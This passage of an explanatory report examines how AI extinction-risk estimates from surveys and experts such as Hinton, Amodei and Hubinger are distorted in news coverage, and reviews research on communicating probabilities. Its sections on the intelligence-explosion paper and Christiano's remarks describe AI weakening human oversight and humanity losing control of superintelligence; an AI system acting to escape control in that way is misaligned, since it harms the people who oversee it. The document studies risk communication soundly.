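This answers the objection for the 2023 survey, because a random quarter of its 2,778 participants is a large enough sample to represent them all. The objection is stronger for the 2022 survey. With 162 answers, a share of one half has a margin of error of about eight points, so "half of researchers" could have been anything from 42% to 58% even if the participants were typical of the field.

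Participants who quit partway could also have skewed the results. AI Impacts says the effect can't be large, because 95% of participants in 2023 finished the survey. It calculates that even if everyone who quit or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the medians would have stayed at 5%. But only 73% finished the 2022 survey, the source of the "half" claim. If everyone who didn't answer the impact question that year would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. This worst case is unlikely, but AI Impacts' argument about 2023 doesn't rule it out.

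### Did the wrong people answer?

The low response rate is a more serious worry, since about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. By that comparison, the survey did about as well as others of its size, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Of those who answered the impact question, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share of everyone contacted who would say the same could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on the views of the people who didn't take part.

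The results could be biased if people's views on the risk affected their decision to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. AI Impacts also found that people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group.

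This last check is the best evidence that the result did not come from people who were very worried about AI. In the Harvard study, the median answer from the audience before a public event on AI risk was in the 40–60% band, far above 5%. The wording was slightly different and the audience was not made up of AI researchers, but the study gives an idea of how a sample of people interested in the subject would answer.

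The check can't rule out bias from the other side. People who find talk of AI catastrophe silly have probably thought little about it, and may also refuse to spend 15 minutes on a survey by a group known for studying it. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Only twelve replied, too few to estimate anything from, and two of them said they didn't want to encourage the consequences they expected from such research.

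Headlines about earlier surveys might have changed who takes part in later ones. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion thread about the 2023 results, a commenter raised the possibility that researchers who had seen the coverage would be more eager to answer if they thought the risk was large, but wasn't sure which way the effect would go. AI Impacts notes that it tripled the number of venues in 2023, which reduced the share of people who could have taken an earlier survey, and the answers stayed similar.

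Bias seems unlikely to have turned a true median near zero into 5%, but a small bias could still change the headline a lot. The share of people giving at least 10% is so close to half that adding or removing a few worried researchers in every hundred would move the median between 5% and 10%.

### Did the wording invite a high answer?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. A related objection is that asking for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who thinks the risk is one in a million may write 1% or 5%.

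Some experimental evidence supports the second objection. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question.

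AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a tiny risk and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so rounding can't explain a median of 5%. It adds that many participants gave 10% or much more, which is too much to be a rounding error, and that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Participants also felt free to answer zero, and on the impact question 36% of them gave a probability of zero to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones, or both.

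The reply addresses rounding but not the possibility that the question itself suggests an answer. A researcher with no settled view may take the question as a sign that the risk is worth a few percent and answer accordingly. The survey's own results show that the format matters. On the impact question, where participants had to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, the mean for extremely bad ones was 9%. On the general question, which mentions only the bad outcome, the mean was 16.2%. The impact question also asked participants to assume that machines can outdo people at everything. If anything, that should have raised its figure, because an AI catastrophe is presumably more likely under that condition.

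The median was 5% in both formats, so the wording seems to have mostly affected people who gave high numbers. As AI Impacts also argues, the answers refute the old assumption that nobody in the field is worried, but the exact percentages are rough guesses. A headline writer who reports "5%" without "about" or "at least" claims more than the people who ran the survey do.

### "Extinction" as shorthand

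AI Impacts accepts the objection to the word "extinction". It says it chose the longer phrase to also cover scenarios that would in effect end humanity without killing everyone, so nobody can tell how much of a participant's 5% was for literal extinction. It thinks the share may be low, because some participants described other disasters in their written comments, and it calls shortening the phrase to "extinction" potentially misleading.

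The shorthand starts in the paper itself, which reports the three direct questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" Gizmodo's headline is close to an answer to that question. Similarly, much of the exaggeration in science news is already in the scientific papers or press releases that journalists work from.

The probability of extinction alone can't be calculated from the survey's answers. A researcher who answered 5% would put extinction at 1% if she thinks it accounts for a fifth of that probability, and at 4.5% if she thinks it accounts for nine-tenths. Grace and colleagues report answers to the narrower question from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median probability that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Subtracting these figures from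 the survey's would make no sense because they came from different people and used a different deadline.

### Researchers' concerns in their own words

A British survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) gave a very different impression of the field. It had more than 4,000 participants, over 50% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and included an open question about their concerns. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

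The open question measures what comes to mind first, so a headline could fairly report that few AI researchers put human extinction at the top of their worries, but not that few think it might happen. Ruth Haas, the engineer, might well name storms or ageing transformers as her biggest worry about the power grid, but she would still put the chance of her AI blackout at 5% to 10% if asked.

AI Impacts' surveys produce much the same ranking when the questions are about concern instead of probability. In 2024, 83% of participants said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. Both are still far above 3%, partly because participants could tick every item on a list.

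AI Impacts considers its own method much better. It says O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, did not make clear how they chose whom to contact, and apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. These complaints are reasonable, although they come from a competitor. They are strong reasons not to use the British survey to estimate a precise share, but a better sample would be unlikely to turn 3% into a majority. Portfolio treats the two surveys as compatible, which seems right.

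Decrypt's "only around 5%" is the probability that a typical researcher gave to catastrophe, while the British 3% is a share of people answering a question about their main concern. Someone who read both could easily think that two surveys had confirmed each other, because both numbers look like small minorities of worried researchers.

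## What happened to named experts' estimates of AI catastrophe

Prominent experts give their own estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe in interviews, on stage or in social media posts, often in one unrehearsed sentence. Reporters repeat these figures with the expert's name attached, whereas surveys of AI researchers combine thousands of anonymous answers. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for one person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

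Nobody seems to have counted how often news stories change these figures, though British researchers have done so for causal claims in health news. The cases that attract attention are mostly errors, so they show how an estimate can change but not how often it does.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on AI, has given two figures for the same risk. In a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, a research group that tests AI models, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave "sort of 10 to 20%" as a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everyone he knew.

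Both figures can be sincere. A forecaster whose well-informed colleagues disagree with him has a reason to doubt his own reasoning and move towards their view. Hinton didn't explain his arithmetic, but suppose his own figure was 55% and his colleagues' average was 5%. If he gave his own view a fifth of the weight, he would get

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%,

the middle of the range he gives in public.

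Quoting only one of Hinton's two figures, "more than 50%" or 10–20%, can mislead. The reference list *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"* gives only the "more than 50%". It quotes him nearly word for word but stops just before he explains why he uses a lower number. Quoting only the 10–20% leaves out that his own reading of the evidence is much gloomier.

In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. According to *AI vs hoomans* (2024), a blog that reposted the Guardian's report, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, told him "you're going up", Hinton answered, "If anything."

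The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV also called the 10–20% range an increase, in *"10-20% Chance...": 'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Hinton's "If anything" gives these reports some support, but his "Not really" counts against them, and he had given the same range six months earlier. The Irish Examiner also describes his previous 10% as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity", which is broader than extinction, so the two figures may not be comparable.

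JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) presented the same 10–20% as a drop from an earlier estimate. It said that Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50% when he left Google in 2023 and had since "recalibrated". This treats his public figure as a replacement for his private one. The newsletter then asked whether readers would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing, which uses only the top of his range.

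In his quoted radio replies, Hinton mentions neither extinction nor a deadline. The "extinction within thirty years" in the coverage comes from the reporters' account of the conversation.

The Indian news site Madhyamam replaced Hinton's 10–20% with words in its headline, *AI could pose an existential threat*, though the article gives the number. Taken literally, the headline is much weaker than Hinton's estimate, because it means only that AI could pose a threat, and a threat may never materialise.

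### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been less specific than Hinton about what he fears. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that "this will go wrong". In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, who runs the news site Axios, asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He gave no deadline or condition with either number.

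All the reports of the 2025 answer kept the 25%, but they attached it to different events:

- Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as the probability that things go south with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity".
- TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a wider group of disasters, including threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI.
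- Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all", but the web address of the article links the 25% to job losses.

Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going really badly, which covers more than extinction, so his probability of extinction could be anything up to 25%. Axios still has the best case for reading his answer as extinction, because he was responding to a question about p(doom).

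The other side of Amodei's estimate changed too. According to TechRadar, he was more focused on the 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Windows Central wrote that he saw a 75% chance that AI won't doom us, which is a much lower standard. His 75% and 25% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably dividing the future loosely into good and bad rather than estimating each outcome separately.

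Amodei's 2023 and 2025 answers are weak evidence that he has become more pessimistic, though readers who compare them will probably conclude that he has, and they may be right. "Go wrong" and "go really, really badly" describe different events, and the 2023 figure came with a "maybe".

### From a warning without a number to "10% by 2030"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement in which Hinton, Amodei and hundreds of others called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, deadline or condition. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, because even a small chance of extinction may deserve attention. Any number in a retelling of the statement would therefore have to come from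 another source. Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether reporters added one.

A warning from September 2026 gained a number in a reply. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* both quote his post.

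News articles soon mixed up the two posts. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, appeared on a minor site called Auton AI News. Its title combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although its summary attributes the 10% correctly. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* ("The probability that AI destroys humanity"), an article in the Canadian newspaper L'Express about whether such figures are credible, keeps Hubinger's deadline but attributes his estimate to Coxon.

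Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critique of p(doom), quotes Hubinger's post exactly, then restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs until September 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger later said that the risk from current models was low, which suggests that he would put even less of the total risk in the first few years.

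Other outlets kept Hubinger's name but changed the estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, on the San Francisco site SFist, dropped "more than" before the 10%. The article's summary adds that the danger applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger's number did not have. This makes the warning milder, because if the 10% applied only without safeguards, the overall probability would be lower.

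The headline of Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) omits the number and replaces a decade with "soon". The page is tagged "ai-assisted", so a language model may have helped write it. The headline of Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* also omits the number, but the article explains that Hubinger was giving a personal view and that Anthropic had not officially adopted the figure. The article also puts "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" in quotation marks, although Hubinger never wrote those words together.

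| Version | Number | Deadline | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Within the next decade | His own |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | More than 10% | Next 10 years | A researcher's |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | None | A researcher's |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Within 10 years | A researcher's |
| Financial Express, headline | None ("could") | The next decade | A researcher's |
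| Newsradio 600 KOGO, headline | None ("could") | "Soon" | A researcher's |
| L'Express, article | 10% | Within 10 years | Coxon's |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon's |

The CBS News headline omits the deadline, but the first sentence of the story gives it. A headline without the number is not necessarily less alarming. People who see "could happen" with no event specified typically take it to mean about 40%, although they would probably choose a lower number if the event were the death of everyone on Earth.

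Hubinger's use of "we" also caused confusion about whose view he was giving. He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the probability. The summary of Scribner (2026) in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* refers to "Anthropic's warning", which suggests an official position. The full headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* goes further, describing companies as "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. The article itself correctly attributes the estimate to one researcher and describes several things Anthropic is doing about the problem.

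Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was joining the company's board, supported Hubinger. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. If that happens, he added, "then most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes both conditions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes only "Most people could die", and its headline changes "most people" to human extinction.

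### One paper, many headlines

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, among them Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper on what might happen once AI systems do most AI research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress in AI into months or less. They write that this "could" happen and that "much uncertainty" remains, but they give no probability.

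Chan and colleagues do give numbers for one part of the argument. Each improvement in AI makes automated researchers more productive, but further improvements also get harder to find. The balance between these effects is called *r*, and progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the areas the 90% interval extends below 1. The estimates also assume that AI can do all the research and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds progress back. A reporter therefore can't turn *r* into a probability of an intelligence explosion.

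In the paper, extinction is the last in a series of uncertain steps. An explosion could weaken human oversight, which could lead to people losing control of AI, which could lead to catastrophes including, "at the extreme", the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. If, for illustration, half of explosions led to a loss of control and half of those losses led to extinction, one explosion in four would lead to extinction.

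The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun left these steps out of its headline. The headline of 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…"지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망"*, states that an intelligence explosion means human extinction, without a "could". In the example above, that would turn 25% into certainty. The article's first sentence includes both "could" and "in extreme cases".

Axios used a milder headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, but it also led with the warning. Olson (2026) wrote that the researchers say self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion. Further down, a paragraph labelled "Reality check" reports them as saying that an explosion is "far from certain". The article thus replaces the paper's "could" with the stronger "will", and its "much uncertainty" with "far from certain", which draws attention to the explosion not happening. Readers who stop before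 the "Reality check" will think the researchers were sure.

The Greek technology site InfoCom then drew on Axios. Its article *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control before a possible 'intelligence explosion'") describes the explosion as uncertain and cites Axios for the obstacles that could prevent it. InfoCom's account is closer to the paper than Axios's. The Greek reporter had another source for other parts of the story, since several passages closely match a summary from GovAI, a research organisation where the paper's first author works.

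The paper describes the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop as "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but the corresponding sentence in the researchers' own GovAI summary, also called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, has only "preliminary". This small change removes information about the quality of the evidence, which people passed on worst in the voice-message experiments.

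The paper's most concrete forecast is that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest that AI will be able to automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. According to a footnote, this assumes that the latest trend continues, with the length of task that AI can complete doubling about every three months. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close* on The Next Web, kept "tentative extrapolations" but changed "will" to "could", which slightly weakens the forecast. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* on the South Korean site iNews24, also used "could", but presented the forecast as the researchers' own view that most such projects could be automated within two years, without mentioning that it was extrapolated from a trend.

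The Romanian site HotNews.ro retold the Guardian's story under the headline *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* ("The 'godfathers of AI' are worried that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'"). The word "will" exaggerates less than it seems to, because people can worry that something will happen without thinking it likely. The article quotes the paper's statement that an explosion "is possible".

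### Lists of p(doom) figures

In autumn 2026 Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told a 14-year-old podcaster that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at "less than 50%, more than 10%", or "somewhere in the 25% range". He isn't an AI researcher, but he was an early investor in Anthropic. He added that the figure could be from 20% to 60%, depending on what counts as a catastrophe, since people disagree about whether to include a future in which humans upload their minds to computers.

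The 25% in Mint's headline, *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*, is a fair choice for a single number. But Bankman-Fried's second answer shows that changing the definition can triple an estimate even when the person's expectations stay the same. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give only a name and a percentage, leaving out the definition.

Axios made such a comparison in September 2026. To show that others had long shared Hubinger's position, it cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's estimate of a risk "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". The article quotes Amodei's wording, but anyone who copies only the names and numbers will make Amodei look the most worried about extinction, which nothing he said supports.

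| Person and date | Number | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2024 | More than 50% privately, 10–20% after allowing for others' views | "The existential threat" | None given |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction, in reporters' words | 30 years, in reporters' words |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
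| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Bankman-Fried, autumn 2026 | About 25%; 20–60% depending on the definition | Extinction | None given |

Taking deadlines into account can reverse which expert appears more worried. Hinton's 10–20% looks at least as high as Hubinger's "more than 10%", but it covers thirty years instead of ten. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's range would be about 3.5% to 7% over ten years, and 10% over ten years would grow to about 27% over thirty. By that calculation Hubinger is clearly more worried. The assumption of constant risk may well be wrong, though. If Hinton thinks that most of the danger lies in the next decade, the original figures are close to comparable. When a list leaves out the deadlines, readers can't tell that the estimates cover different periods.

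The entries are also not independent, so an average of them is less informative than the length of the list suggests. Hinton's public figure, for example, already includes the opinions of people he knows, some of whom may appear in the same list. The list also can't replace a survey, because the people on it chose to speak or reporters chose to ask them.

Even the notation can cause errors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was "around 0.1", meaning one in ten. Someone listing estimates as percentages could copy this as 0.1%, which is a hundred times too small.

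Two people can also give the same number for different reasons. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning about superintelligence, distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Suppose one person puts the risk at 60% because she believes no safety method will work, and another does so because he expects governments not to use methods that would. If governments acted, the first estimate would barely change, but the second might fall to 5%. According to the page, if most high figures are of the second kind and everyone takes them for the first, people may give up on measures that would have worked.

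## Ways of keeping an estimate intact

Most remedies that researchers have tested protect only the number in an estimate, as it passes from a written report to its first reader. The simplest is to print the official range next to the probability phrase.

### The range beside the phrase

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Some participants had no guide to the phrases. Some could click a link to the ICD 203 table, which gives a probability range for each phrase, and some could hover the mouse over a phrase to see its range. The rest saw the range in brackets within the sentence. Everyone gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's writers had in mind.

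The researchers scored each answer by how much the participant's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% with no guide. The pop-up (40%) and the linked table (39%) were little better than no guide.

The main reason was that many people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with a link ever clicked it, typically for two of the eight sentences. The participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more diligent than ordinary readers. A definition in an appendix is likely to help someone skimming a report even less.

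Brackets also help in other languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested them on sentences from climate reports with 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Everyone could consult the IPCC's table of what the phrases mean, but one group also saw the range beside each phrase. In every sample, people placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%, although the IPCC uses it for 90% or more. Printing the ranges doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

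Even so, Wintle and colleagues found that only about 40% of the answers from people who saw the ranges were within them. The IPCC's nested ranges may have confused some readers. People's views on climate change also affected their answers, perhaps because some gave the probability they believed instead of the one the authors meant. Readers with firm views about AI might do the same with an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

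### Words, numbers or both

A forecast that gives a probability as a number may not need a phrase such as "likely" as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw a NATO scale that defines "unlikely" as 10–40% and "likely" as 60–90%. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, which gave the probability as a phrase, a numerical range or both. For some of those who got only a phrase, the scale they saw had no numbers.

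The table compares the results with those of the earlier trials. The scales and scoring methods differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Trial and measure | Phrase only | Phrase, with the scale shown separately | Phrase and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues, overlap with the official range | 32% | 39% | 66% | — |
| Wintle and colleagues, best estimate within the range | 59% | 64% | 82% | — |
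| Budescu and colleagues, best estimate within the range | — | 27% | 40% | — |
| Mandel and Irwin, overlap with the official range | 33% | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Mandel and Irwin, best estimate within the range | — | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Readers who got only the numerical range did as well as those who got both the range and a phrase. Readers who got only a phrase could barely tell "likely" from "unlikely", and the median answer for each was about 50%. Nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50%. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't turn phrases into numbers at all.

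People who had no percentage to go on may have taken some of those answers from the scenario, because the forecast was about "half" of the civilians. But when the researchers left out everyone who had answered within one percentage point of 50%, the phrase-only group still agreed least with the scale.

Adding a phrase to a number can also distort the estimate. Mandel and Irwin cite a trial by Knapp and colleagues (2016) in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Those who saw "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than those who saw only the figure. If a writer wants both, the number should probably come first. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event happened, forecasters who had put the phrase first lost more credibility than those who had put the number first.

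The bracketed range can also introduce an error, because it shows the scale's range for the phrase rather than the original estimate. Under ICD 203, Ruth Haas's 5% to 10% becomes "very unlikely (5–20%)". A reader who interprets this correctly will think she allows for a risk of 20%, twice her upper figure. That reader would count as a success in the trials, which measured agreement with the scale and had no original estimate to compare.

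In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) proposes that report writers always print a numerical range beside the verbal term, with the option of narrowing it when they have good enough evidence. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)". Haas could then write "very unlikely (5–10%)", which keeps her estimate.

### Arithmetic with phrases

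Readers sometimes have to combine several estimates, such as when AI would cause a catastrophe only after a series of steps. Suppose there are four steps, and each is "likely" if the previous ones have happened. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% gets an overall probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%, while one who takes it to mean 85% gets 52%. These readers would disagree about whether the catastrophe is more likely than not, even though both accept that each step is "likely".

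In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) asked people in four experiments to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Among both intelligence analysts and members of the public, those given exact numbers were more accurate and more consistent than those given phrases, and relied less on guesswork. But in the largest experiment, with 343 people, those given ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" did no better than those given phrases.

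A range shows how unsure the forecaster is but is hard to use in a calculation. Adding a best estimate gives readers a single number to calculate with. It also helps readers who misjudge which values in the range are most probable. Dhami and Mandel found that some people take the top of a range to be the correct figure, while others base their decisions on the bottom.

### Scales that follow readers

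Another approach is to define the phrases by what readers already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Wintle and colleagues did the same for the seven ICD 203 phrases, with 809 people.

The simpler method uses only people's best estimates. Researchers count how many people gave each number for each phrase and put the boundary between two phrases where the counts are equal. If as many people chose 40% for "unlikely" as for "roughly even chance", the boundary is 40%. The other method also uses the lowest and highest numbers each person accepts. Suppose someone says that "unlikely" means 20% but could be anything from 10% to 40%. The phrase fits 20% fully, 30% half as well, and 10% and 40% not at all. Researchers average these scores over everyone to get a curve for each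 phrase, and put the boundaries where neighbouring curves cross.

Budescu and his colleagues used Americans' answers to build a scale that matches probability words to numerical ranges, then tested it on Australian and British answers. About 40% of interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most still fell outside because people disagree about what the words mean, and no single set of ranges can suit them all.

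These scales also work poorly at the extremes, because people on average take phrases such as "almost no chance" to mean probabilities too far from zero. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for the smallest risks, such as 0–1%, whatever the public takes them to mean. Otherwise, most estimates of extinction risk from AI would fall in the same bin as much larger risks.

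When a journalist copies a phrase without its definition, the phrase should lose less of its meaning if it comes from a scale built from readers' answers than from an official one, because the ranges are closer to what people already assume. The average reader will be less wrong, but readers would still differ from one another as widely as they did in the Dutch survey, whichever scale the original writer used.

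### Beyond the first reader

In all of these trials, participants read the original sentence themselves, and nobody passed it on. Brackets work for first readers, but it is unknown whether people keep them when they retell the estimate. In 2022 Dhami and Mandel wrote that research had yet to establish whether the degree of uncertainty changes along a chain of communication, and whether words or numbers make that distortion worse.

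The on-screen reminder in the voice-message experiments by Graeber, Noy and Roth comes closest to testing a way to keep an estimate intact when it is retold. It preserved some information about reliability, but more of the forecast itself was lost. Instructing language models to preserve certainty also helped only partly.

Without a direct test of these methods, the best guide is what people tend to drop when they retell an estimate, which is mostly information about its reliability. A separate sentence about the basis of an estimate will therefore probably be dropped before long. A writer can make this less likely by putting the number, event, deadline and source in one sentence, so that anyone who quotes it passes on all four.

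### The case against numbers

Some people object that numbers make a vague judgment look exact. Alan Barnes met this objection when his Canadian intelligence unit began printing numbers beside its probability phrases, a practice that lasted from 2004 to 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts feared that percentages would look like scientific measurements, so the unit used tenths, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes reported that his staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments, but he was describing his own unit and had no comparison group. Tenths would also be too coarse for most AI extinction estimates, since 3% rounds to 0/10.

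Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not act on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though they do not object to such forecasting as an academic exercise. Restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download, for example, would disadvantage people who benefit from them, and a government has to be able to justify that.

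Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs either past cases or a reliable theory behind it. Car insurers can look at accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid from thousands of small impacts and the physics that links an asteroid's energy to how often such impacts occur. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the risk of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they have no such basis. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is much help in judging whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

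They say a forecaster's track record can't fill the gap either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overestimates one-in-a-million risks. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Much of that is due to luck in which events each forecaster gets. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about a hundred thousand. That is still far more than one person could make, so their conclusion holds.

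Their best evidence is the disagreement among forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

### Replies to the objections

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that numbers give speculation undeserved authority. This complaint is most justified for headlines and lists of p(doom) figures, because an estimate's basis is one of the easiest parts to lose in retelling. Without it, "3%" looks the same whether it came from accident records or a hunch. The complaint is weaker against an original estimate that states its basis. Haas wrote that her figure was her own judgment after some reading, and nobody who reads that should mistake it for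 a measurement.

A second way to keep an estimate intact is to show its uncertainty. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, but warns that averages are misleading here and prefers a diagram of the whole spread of possible risks. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 12%, for example, the average is 1.65%, which is wrong in both cases. Showing the spread is more honest than giving a single figure, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a diagram is hard to repeat in conversation.

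The most persuasive reply is that vague words have the same weakness but hide it. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, yet an analyst using ICD 203 would probably call both "almost no chance". This disagreement makes Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates, but it is visible only because the forecasters gave numbers.

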